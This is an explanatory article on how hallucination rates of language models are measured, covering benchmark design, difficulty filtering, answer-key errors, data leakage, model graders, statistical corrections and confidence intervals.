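| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The method lowers every model's score in the first column by 3 to 13 points. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the first two columns. That share fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who went by accuracy alone would reject a method that removed about two thirds of the wrong answers in three of the four models.

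In the other three columns the method raises every score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt it, but the evidence is less uniform than that. With no penalty, the method no longer involves abstaining, so the gains of one or two points in the third column come from choosing between two answers. They don't show that a model can abstain more and still do well on accuracy. In the second column, a hidden penalty is enough to make the abstaining version worthwhile.

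Stating the rule most clearly helps the ordinary answers. With a penalty of 1, telling the model about the penalty raised the score by 20 points for Grok, 13 for GPT-5, 7 for Claude and 3 for Gemini. For Grok and Claude, adding that sentence to the prompt helped about as much as using the two-answer method without it, and it doesn't require a second answer.

Stating the rule also makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, while no other model in the table gained more than a point. Claude had apparently been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. The same instruction caused the earlier jump in GPT-5-mini's wrong answers, but it also raised the model's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%, enough to overtake o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell by 61.7 points and its right answers rose by 5.8, so only about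 9% of the added guesses were correct. By the threshold formula, abstaining on those questions was the better choice for any penalty above about 0.1.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model's ordinary answers had a negative average score, so it would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the prompt had told the model to answer only above that threshold. Testing at only one penalty would not show whether a model can adjust how often it abstains as the threshold changes.

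Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because users rarely state a confidence threshold or a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to follow stated scoring rules and still guess when the prompt contains none. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since it changed the prompts of finished models and did not train any on open rubrics. Kalai and colleagues also see a use for closed rubrics whose penalties depend on the subject. These could test whether a model recognises, without being told, that a question about a lift's capacity calls for more caution than one about an acronym.

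To estimate how often users see false answers, a tester should leave the scoring rule out of the prompt, unless the product's own instructions contain one. To find out whether a model can be more careful when the stakes are higher, the tester can rerun the same questions with several stated penalties for wrong answers and report the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each penalty.

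## Choosing the questions

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, came first in one hallucination test and last in another. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, asked models to summarise articles. It found hallucinations in 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, the lowest rate on its leaderboard. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 models short factual questions without search. Flash-Lite got about 74% wrong and ranked last.

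The results don't conflict. Summarising tests whether a model keeps to a text in front of it, while the short questions test what it remembers and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. Testers use five main types of question:

| Type | What a hallucination looks like | What the tester needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Short question, no search | A wrong name, date or number | A list of right answers |
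| Request for a long answer | A false detail among true ones | Sources, or a list of facts for each question |
| Question about a document | A statement the document doesn't support | The document |
| Question with a false premise or no answer | An invented answer | A note on what is wrong with the question |
| Request that produces names, such as software packages | A name that doesn't exist | A complete public register |

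### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA, the source of several results in earlier sections, belongs to the first type. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it as a question set that is quick to run and hard for the models of the time, which scored below 50%. People wrote the questions, and at least two people supplied a supporting web page for each answer. A typical question asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Short answers are easy to check, but the paper leaves open whether a model that improves on them also makes fewer mistakes in long answers.

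Haas and colleagues at Google found many faults in the set. For example, 119 questions were about the founding of municipalities in Colombia, and about a third of all questions had a date as the answer. Some answers in the key were wrong, and some questions had more than one defensible answer. The researchers cut the set in steps from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and recorded the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, after each step. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted almost every question, so its score is close to its accuracy.

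| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions whose sources disagree | 1,073 | 56.5 |
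| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the 73 easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Removing the first 3,108 questions hardly changed Gemini's score. Correcting the answer key then raised it by 4.4 points, although the model's ability was the same. In the last step, the researchers removed 73 more questions to leave developers room for improvement, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. Gemini must have answered nearly all of those 73 correctly. Its 58.4% on 1,073 questions is about 627 right answers. If all 73 had been among them, 554 out of 1,000 would remain, or 55.4%, close to the actual 55.6%.

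The effects of a better key and a harder selection of questions roughly cancelled out, so anyone who compares only the first and last rows will wrongly conclude that the corrections made no difference.

### How Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience

People wrote SimpleQA by hand. AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist knowledge from the previous section, relies on software to write its questions. Jackson and colleagues describe the process for the original 6,000 questions:

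1. **Choose the topics.** They picked 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These six domains account for 44% of US wages.
2. **Collect sources.** They gathered official documentation and well-known publications, in the latest version where possible.
3. **Write the questions.** An automated agent turned facts from the sources into questions with a short, exact answer.
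4. **Repair or reject unclear questions.** "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the revised question specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent discarded a question about when somebody last modified the Python 3.13 documentation, because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.
5. **Filter for difficulty.** They ran the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set hard. The aim was questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

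People only reviewed and validated the questions, so adding topics or replacing old questions takes little work. But each question and its answer come from the same reading of the same source, so if the agent misreads a sentence, the answer key will contain the mistake.

In November 2025 Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the questions so that developers could test their own models, and kept the other 5,400 private. By October 2026 models had improved so much that many questions no longer distinguished between them. Artificial Analysis removed these "saturated" questions and the 600 public ones, corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, some of them new, so more than half of the original 6,000 must have been removed.

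Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change of questions. The effect depends on which fraction the tester reports. Suppose a model answers 4,000 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,000 wrong, and abstains on 1,000. The tester then deletes 2,000 of the questions the model answered correctly.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong per question | 17% | 25% |
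| Wrong per attempt | 20% | 33% |
| Wrong per miss | 50% | 50% |
| Net score | 50 | 25 |

Wrong per miss, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, isn't affected because it doesn't count right answers. The new and corrected questions can still change it between versions, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be read as a trend.

### Long answers

Short questions don't measure how often a model includes a false detail in a page of otherwise accurate text. HalluHard measures this by sampling cited claims from each answer and checking them against their sources. In any such test, the model's answers determine which claims can be checked. A model that states only well-known facts will therefore have a lower hallucination rate than one that attempts the details, even if the second has learned more facts.

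A tester can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what a good answer has to include. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 1,500 questions about images. These questions make up one of four tests in FACTS, a Google suite that also covers short questions, web search and documents. For each question, people listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. An answer passes if it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

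For one question, the model had to describe a mural of the alphabet. Its answer covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's black signature as white. A vague answer would have avoided that mistake but still failed for lack of content.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate on the image questions in the December 2025 results, with 46.9%, ahead of GPT-5 with 44.1%. GPT-5's answers contained a contradiction less often (35% against 41%), but they covered the essential facts less often (60% against 68%). A tester who looked only for false statements would have ranked GPT-5 higher.

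The lists take a lot of work, and a false claim can go undetected if it is about something that isn't on the list, in the image or common knowledge. HalluHard's searches can catch such a claim if it comes with a citation.

### Questions about a supplied document

If a model has to answer from a document, the tester can check the answer without knowing whether the document is true. For the FACTS Grounding test, people found documents of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and wrote requests that call for long answers. One request is for a summary of the complications in a study of pregnancies after the age of 40. They instructed the model to use only the document. They also avoided requests that need creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics, so that a failure would usually mean the model had departed from the text.

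Two language models judge each answer. The answer fails if any claim in it lacks support. It also fails if it doesn't address the request, as when a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company faced challenges.

A model can score very differently when it answers from documents than when it answers from memory. In the FACTS results, OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% of the short closed-book questions right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6%. On the document-based requests, 62.1% of Claude's responses passed, compared with 36.2% of o3's.

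Vectara's board uses a narrower task. Its current version contains 7,731 private articles, roughly half of them simple (a news article about panic attacks, for example) and half complex (a technical manual for a processor). The previous version had only 1,000 articles, and the best models had bunched together at the top. A test run has three steps:

1. The model receives an article with instructions to summarise it in at most 20% of its length, without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. If it can't summarise the article, it should reply with a fixed sentence saying so.
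2. A detector, which is one of Vectara's own commercial products, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that line. Refusals don't count.

A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing the hard articles. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the top 25 leaves out models that summarised fewer than 95%.

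When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Several other reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the requests. Both tests measure faithfulness to a document, but FACTS requires longer answers and counts unhelpful ones as failures. Vectara also found higher rates for complex articles and generally for longer ones, so the same models would have had lower rates on a set of short news items.

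### Questions with a false premise or no answer

The questions in all the tests so far have good answers. Users also ask questions based on false assumptions, and a model designed to be helpful may answer as if those assumptions were true. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) includes many questions of this kind. It is written in Arabic, which has few hallucination tests. One question asks in which year Mohammed Abdu sang with Umm Kulthum. They never performed together, so any year a model gives is a hallucination. Another asks which side of the road you have to drive on, but the answer depends on the country.

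Alansari and Luqman started with 1,500 questions. Native speakers wrote most of them, and the rest are translations from TruthfulQA, an English test of common misconceptions. Each question came with a link to a reliable source. The researchers removed 347 questions that were duplicates, ambiguous, matters of opinion or poorly supported, then tested 17 models on the other 1,153. They kept the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 new questions of the kinds that had made models hallucinate, without looking at individual responses.

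The finished set has 827 questions, of which only 69 are false-premise questions and 371 are ordinary knowledge questions. The mixture is useful because a model that rejected every premise would score perfectly on false-premise questions alone but would get the ordinary ones wrong.

People labelled the answers of the same 17 models. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucinations, at 25.2%, and Noon, a small Arabic model, had the highest, at 85.0%. Every model had trouble with false premises and deliberately confusing wording. "I don't know" does not count as a hallucination, whether or not the question has an answer. So a tester who wants to know whether a model notices false premises should separately count the answers that point them out.

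### Names that a register can check

When a model writes code, it often names packages to install, and these names can be checked against public registers that list every package that exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used this check to repeat a well-known study of models from 2023 and 2024. It reused the original prompts, which consist of 20,163 programming questions from Stack Overflow and 19,806 written by a language model, split evenly between Python and JavaScript.

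Five models answered each prompt once in April 2026, producing 199,840 answers (five are missing). A program extracted the package names from install commands and import statements. In November, Churilov looked up the names in PyPI and npm, the package registries for Python and JavaScript. A name counted as missing from the registries only if two separate lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

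All figures in the table are percentages. The second column gives the share of answers in which the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | No usable code | Invented packages, per package mention | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
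| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer. Its per-answer rate is low mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Counting only answers with usable code raises that rate from 2.15% to about 3.1%, above Haiku's 2.4% and DeepSeek's 2.7%. Churilov ran it at minimal reasoning effort to save money, so the table may not show its best performance.

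In the original study, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. The 2026 models are no better than the best of 2024, though DeepSeek, the one open model among them, has caught up with the commercial ones. The 2026 models aren't the strongest available late that year, but they are far more reliable than the small models that Djire and colleagues tested, which invented about 30% of their packages at the default setting.

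Generating the answers cost about $1,160, but the register made grading them easy. A computer could check all the names in two rounds that together took less than two and a half hours, without anyone having to read or interpret an answer.

Lookups can also produce errors that are easy to miss. In Python, a package's import name can differ from its package name. For example, a program that contains "import yaml" normally needs a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such import names as inventions and compared them with a package list from 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks cut the number of mentions counted as invented from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model answered, and most of the rest were strings that no register would accept as a name. Every model's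 rate fell by about a fifth.

Even a correct lookup shows only that a package exists. The package may be useless for the task, or dangerous. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. For 13 of them, npm had replaced the malware with a placeholder, so a simple lookup would report that the package exists. Checking a register also doesn't catch errors in the rest of the answer, such as a call to a function that a real package doesn't have.

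### Questions chosen because models fail them

SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, HalluScore and two of the four FACTS tests (closed-book questions and web search) all used some kind of difficulty filter. This makes sense because a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help anyone choose between them. But a hallucination rate from a filtered set applies to hard questions, and it can be many times higher than the rate on the unfiltered set.

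FACTS uses a strict filter to choose its short closed-book questions. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflect the interests of many users and chose those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, supplied provisional answers, and the researchers kept a question only if Wikipedia supported the answer. They then gave the questions to five open models without search and removed every question that any of the five got right. The final set has 2,104 questions, all of which the five models failed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of them correctly and would presumably do much better on the questions people typically ask.

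Filtering can raise the measured rate even when no question is harder than another. Suppose 17 models each hallucinate on 10% of questions, purely by chance and independently of one another. A tester keeps the questions on which at least three models failed, which is about 24% of them. Among those, the average failure rate is

$$\frac{E[\text{failures} \mid \text{at least 3}]}{17} = \frac{3.46}{17} \approx 20\%.$$

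The rate has doubled because the tester kept questions that the models had got wrong by chance. Fresh answers to the same questions would bring it back to 10%. In HalluScore, however, Alansari and Luqman tested the same 17 models they had used as the filter, and set the temperature to zero where they could, so a model would tend to repeat its mistakes. This affects the 327 filtered questions but not the 500 that the researchers wrote afterwards. Luck also has a smaller effect in practice than in this example, because real errors aren't independent and models often fail on the same questions.

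The filter can also be unfair to particular models. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help pick hard questions. Of the three, they tested only GPT-4o on the finished set, where it scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. Most of the other models changed by less than two points. This fits a filter that lowers the scores of the models used in it, although the researchers also changed the answer key and the mix of topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

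Cheng and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by using open models to filter the closed-book questions and testing commercial models. Another precaution is to set aside a random sample of questions before filtering and report the rate on that sample too.

The source of the questions affects the measured rate even without a filter. In Churilov's study, the models invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages they named in response to the two groups of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% in response to the two groups written by a language model. A tester who used only the model-written questions would have reported roughly twice the rate of one who used only the Stack Overflow questions. Neither source necessarily resembles what programmers ask today, and matching a test to real use takes separate work.

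### Errors in the answer key

If the key is wrong, a right answer counts as a hallucination. Let $e$ be the share of questions a model really gets wrong and $k$ the share of questions with a wrong key. If the model answers everything and never happens to make the same mistake as the key, its measured error rate is

$$(1-k)\,e + k.$$

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that errs on 40% of questions appears to err on 43%, which is a minor difference, but a model that errs on 4% appears to err on 8.8%, more than twice its true rate. An answer key that was accurate enough for the models of 2024 can therefore be too inaccurate for those of 2026.

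Filtering for difficulty increases the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because those questions look hard. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key. Five models all miss the same 196 of the 980 sound questions (20%), and they are also marked wrong on the 20 bad ones. If the tester keeps only the questions that all five were marked wrong on, the share with a wrong key rises from 2% to more than 9%.

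The remedy is to check the answer key after filtering, when fewer questions remain and a larger share of them are suspect. For FACTS, three people independently verified each closed-book question that survived the filter, using the web and not just the page Gemini had found. They corrected a faulty question if they could do so without changing what the user wanted to know, and otherwise discarded it. Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with the answers of several models that could search the web, and removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

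### Answers that go out of date

An answer key can also go out of date. Question writers usually prevent this by putting a date in the question, as in HalluScore's question about Qatar's value-added tax rate in 2025. For the FACTS questions that require a web search, the researchers kept a question only if three people all judged that its answer was unlikely to change in the next five years.

These rules leave out some of the questions that people most need answered correctly, such as who currently holds an office or what a medicine costs. A tester who wants to include them has to update the answer key before every run and record the date of each answer.

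Registers also change over time. By November 2026, about six months after the models invented 2,282 package names, somebody had registered 25 of them. Churilov compared the date of each package with the time of the model's answer and still counted these 25 as hallucinations. A tester who checked only the current register would have accepted them as real packages, including at least one that contained malware.

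### Questions that leak into training data

The questions and answers of a public test can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then answer those questions from memory but hallucinate as often as before on everything else. Churilov's prompts have been public since January 2025, so they may be in the newer models' training data. He warns that this could make his measured hallucination rates too low, and he had no fresh prompts for comparison.

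Testers often respond by keeping questions private. Vectara publishes none of its articles, and each FACTS test has a public and a private part. Outsiders can't check a private answer key for errors. The questions also aren't fully private, because a tester who runs a commercial model through the company's own interface sends them to the company.

Another approach is to compare scores on public and private questions. If a model has memorised the public ones, it should do better on them. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models, using the net score. The correlation between the two scores was 0.991, and on average the public score was 0.2 points lower.

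The correlation shows that the public and private questions rank the models in nearly the same order. It would be just as high if every model had gained ten points on the public questions, but the average difference rules that out. Together, the two numbers are good evidence that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole set and that there was no widespread leak at the time.

They don't exclude a leak in a single model. If one of the 86 models had gained ten points by memorising the public questions, the average would have moved by only 0.12 points. The comparison would also miss a leak that affected both groups of questions equally. Most importantly, Artificial Analysis made the comparison at launch, after removing the 600 questions that had been public for almost a year. Models released before then had little opportunity to train on the new public set. To detect leaks in later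 models, someone has to compare each new model's own public and private scores.

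## Grading the answers and computing the rate

A large test of a model produces tens of thousands of answers, so most testers now use another language model to grade them. The grader's mistakes can raise or lower the measured hallucination rate. Even with a perfect grader, the rate would have a margin of error, because a test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask.

### Matching an answer to a reference

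For short questions, a program can compare the answer with the reference answer character by character. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it marks "16th of March" wrong when the reference answer is "March 16". Many testers therefore give a grading model the question and both answers, and prompt it to judge whether the two answers agree.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) graded 58,752 answers from 18 models this way. The test, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers at a temperature of 0, using written rules for comparing numbers, units of time and multiple-choice letters. The software removed the model's reasoning before grading and counted an empty answer as a failure. The grader has to judge the final answer because smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step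 by step and then gave a different one.

To check the grader, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review one failed answer from each of the 1,492 model-question pairs that had at least one. It judged about 3% of the failed answers to be correct or at least defensible, which is about 0.3% of all answers. The grader therefore seldom failed a good answer. The review didn't cover answers the grader had passed, so it doesn't measure how many of those were wrong.

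### Splitting a long answer into claims and checking them

A biography or a report has no single reference answer. OpenAI graded such answers for GPT-5 with its o3 model, in two steps:

1. o3 reads the answer and lists every factual claim that is relevant to the prompt.
2. A program sorts the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to a fresh copy of o3, along with the original prompt and the full answer. That copy searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

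This procedure produced the percentages for LongFact and FActScore in the section on how errors develop.

The way a grader splits an answer into claims can change the rate. Suppose James Frida Zhu was born on 16 March 2042, and a model writes that he "was born on 16 May 2042 and is a Taurus". A grader that treats the date as one claim finds two claims, both false. A grader that counts the year separately finds three claims, two of them false. Such differences partly cancel out over a long answer, but two testers who split answers differently shouldn't compare their rates.

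The tester also needs a rule for claims marked "unsure". If 90 of 100 claims are marked true, 4 false and 6 unsure, the hallucination rate is 4% of all claims, 4.3% if the unsure claims are excluded, or 10% if they are counted as hallucinations. The choice matters most for obscure subjects, where a search often finds nothing.

o3 was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own answers. It may have passed some errors because it would have made the same ones itself. That would make o3's rate look too low, so the real gap between o3 and the more accurate GPT-5 could be larger than the reported one.

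### Comparing the grader with people

Researchers usually check a model grader by having people judge the same material. OpenAI reports doing this for a different grader, a model with web access that it used on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

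This is plausible because people make mistakes even on easy material. In Kelly and colleagues' study, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Someone checking dozens of claims may well miss an error that a thorough web search would find.

OpenAI's check still leaves several things untested:

- **Claims the grader never listed.** People saw only the claims the grader had extracted. If it overlooked a false sentence, nobody had a chance to catch it.
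- **Errors that both sides missed.** OpenAI inspected the disagreements. A false claim that both the grader and the person accepted counts as agreement.
- **The two-step o3 grader.** The 75% belongs to the other grader, so it says little about the LongFact and FActScore results.

A single agreement figure also can't show how far the measured rate is from the true one. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the true rate is 10%. A grader that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 250 true claims gives a rate of 35%. One that misses all 100 and wrongly flags 150 true claims gives a rate of 15%. Both graders agree with the truth on 75% of the claims.

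A stronger check would have people read a random sample of whole answers and list the claims themselves. Where they and the grader disagreed, other people would decide without knowing which verdict was the grader's. Current guidance asks for at least the basic check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union support, tells testers to validate model graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

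### A grader who knows the truth

Human graders usually depend on sources that may be wrong or incomplete. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by asking models for his own biography. He is a software researcher who isn't widely known and has no known namesakes. He read each reply and counted the false statements, such as a birth year of 1978 instead of 1981, a doctorate from the wrong university, and awards he never won.

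Monperrus's results table lists 33 models. Thirteen made no errors, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made at least ten. He didn't divide these counts by the number of claims, so they aren't rates. The longest biography, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long as the shortest, an error-free one from GPT-5-nano. Counting errors took some judgement even for Monperrus, who was the subject of the biographies. He reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in his text but seven in his table.

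Monperrus then tested five models as graders. Each received a biography and a list of the false facts he had found across all the biographies, and had to pick out the ones that appeared in that biography. In the table, precision is the share of the grader's flags that were right, and recall is the share of the known errors it found. The last column, recall divided by precision, is the number of errors the grader would report for every 100 real ones.

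| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Errors reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 | 89 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the right total, although it missed 43% of the errors and 39% of its flags were wrong. The two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out. On another set of answers they might not, so a plausible total doesn't show that a grader is reliable.

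The graders had an easier task than those in most hallucination tests, because Monperrus had already found the errors. Gemini 3 Pro, the best grader, had put four false facts into its own biography of him. It could recognise a listed error without having the correct facts, but as Monperrus notes, a grader that works this way can't find new errors.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can remove their average effect. It takes two numbers:

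- **Sensitivity** is the share of real hallucinations that the grader flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound answers that the grader passes.

The flagged answers consist of real hallucinations that the grader caught and sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

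$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose the grader flags 6% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is then 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 390 are hallucinations, and the grader flags 312 of them. It also flags 288 of the other 9,610, so almost half of its 600 flags are mistaken.

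The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model graders. Their version counts correct answers instead of hallucinations, so anyone using it to compute a hallucination rate has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

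Lee and colleagues also show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The grader in the example gives the right rate only when the true rate is 0.03/0.23, or about 13%. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. A model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 3%. If a company halved its model's true rate from 4% to 2%, the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 6.1% to 4.5%.

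When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. With a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate in the example rises from 3.9% to 5.1%. At 0.96 it falls to 2.6%, and at 0.94 it is zero. If the formula gives a negative number, the specificity estimate may be too low, or the sample may contain unusually few errors.

### When the correction makes things worse

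The correction fails if the grader can barely tell true answers from false ones. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags true and false answers equally often. In the example it is 0.77. If it were 0.1, the formula would multiply any error in the numerator by ten.

The correction can also fail when a tester measures the grader's accuracy on one model's answers and applies it to another's. Suppose models A and B both hallucinate 4% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.97 for A but 0.95 for B, perhaps because B writes in a more complicated style. The grader flags 6.1% of A's answers and 8.0% of B's. If the tester corrects both with A's figures, the estimated rates are 4.0% for A and 6.5% for B. The correction widens the gap from 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points,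 even though the true rates are equal. Testing more answers would make the tester more confident in this false difference without reducing it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in real data. Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. In one of the biology comparisons, using a shared correction for both models made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the estimates were much more reliable. The remedy is to measure J separately for each model and publish it with the corrected rates. The models in this experiment are weak by current standards, but the remedy applies to strong models too.

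Fiedler's simulations favour a method called PPI++, which uses human labels for some of the same model's answers. It starts with the hallucination rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it by comparing how often the grader flags the labelled answers and the rest. Suppose people find hallucinations in 4.0% of the labelled answers, and the grader flags 6.5% of the labelled answers and 6.0% of the others. The labelled answers seem to be slightly worse than average, so the method lowers the estimate. If it gives the difference a weight of one half, the estimate falls to 3.75%. The method picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

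Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled answers come from a different mix of questions than the rest of the test. The Rogan–Gladen formula can handle a different mix, provided the grader's two error rates stay the same. For a single model, the safest choice is probably to have people label a random sample of its answers from the test itself, which makes their objection much less important.

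### The margin of error

Even correct grading leaves the luck of the draw. If 60 out of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, the rate is 6%, but another 1,000 questions of the same kind might have given 52 or 71. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard statistics for language-model tests at a time when companies often put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be chance. The standard error of the rate is

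$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}} = 0.0075,$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 4.5% to 7.5%. If many testers drew their own questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula breaks down if no answer fails. With 0 errors in 300 answers, it gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never hallucinate. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be before 300 clean answers became very unlikely. Setting the probability of that result at 5%,

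$$(1 - r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 1.0\%.$$

Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation of this one-sided limit. The two-sided Wilson interval, which Kelly and colleagues used where a model had no failures, is slightly more cautious, with an upper limit of 1.3%. Both limits assume perfect grading. If the grader catches only 80% of hallucinations, the 1.0% limit applies to those it would catch, and the limit for all hallucinations is about 1.25%.

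Evaluators should also state which questions an interval covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The usual formula suits the second but gives too wide an interval for the first, where the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test's questions even when there is too little evidence to say which is better on similar ones.

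Keller and colleagues also fitted statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question, using results from 22 language models on three tests. This narrowed the intervals for the wider target but required more assumptions. Most testers can manage without these models, but they can hardly leave out the interval. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide for public comment. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

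### Adding the grader's uncertainty

A tester who corrects the rate has to widen the interval as well, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If people have labelled $m_F$ false answers and $m_S$ sound ones, the approximate standard error of the corrected rate $r$ is

$$SE = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + r^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_F} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_S}},$$

where $p$ is the observed rate among $n$ answers, $Se$ is the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. This is Lee and colleagues' formula rewritten for hallucinations, without the small adjustments they add for modest samples.

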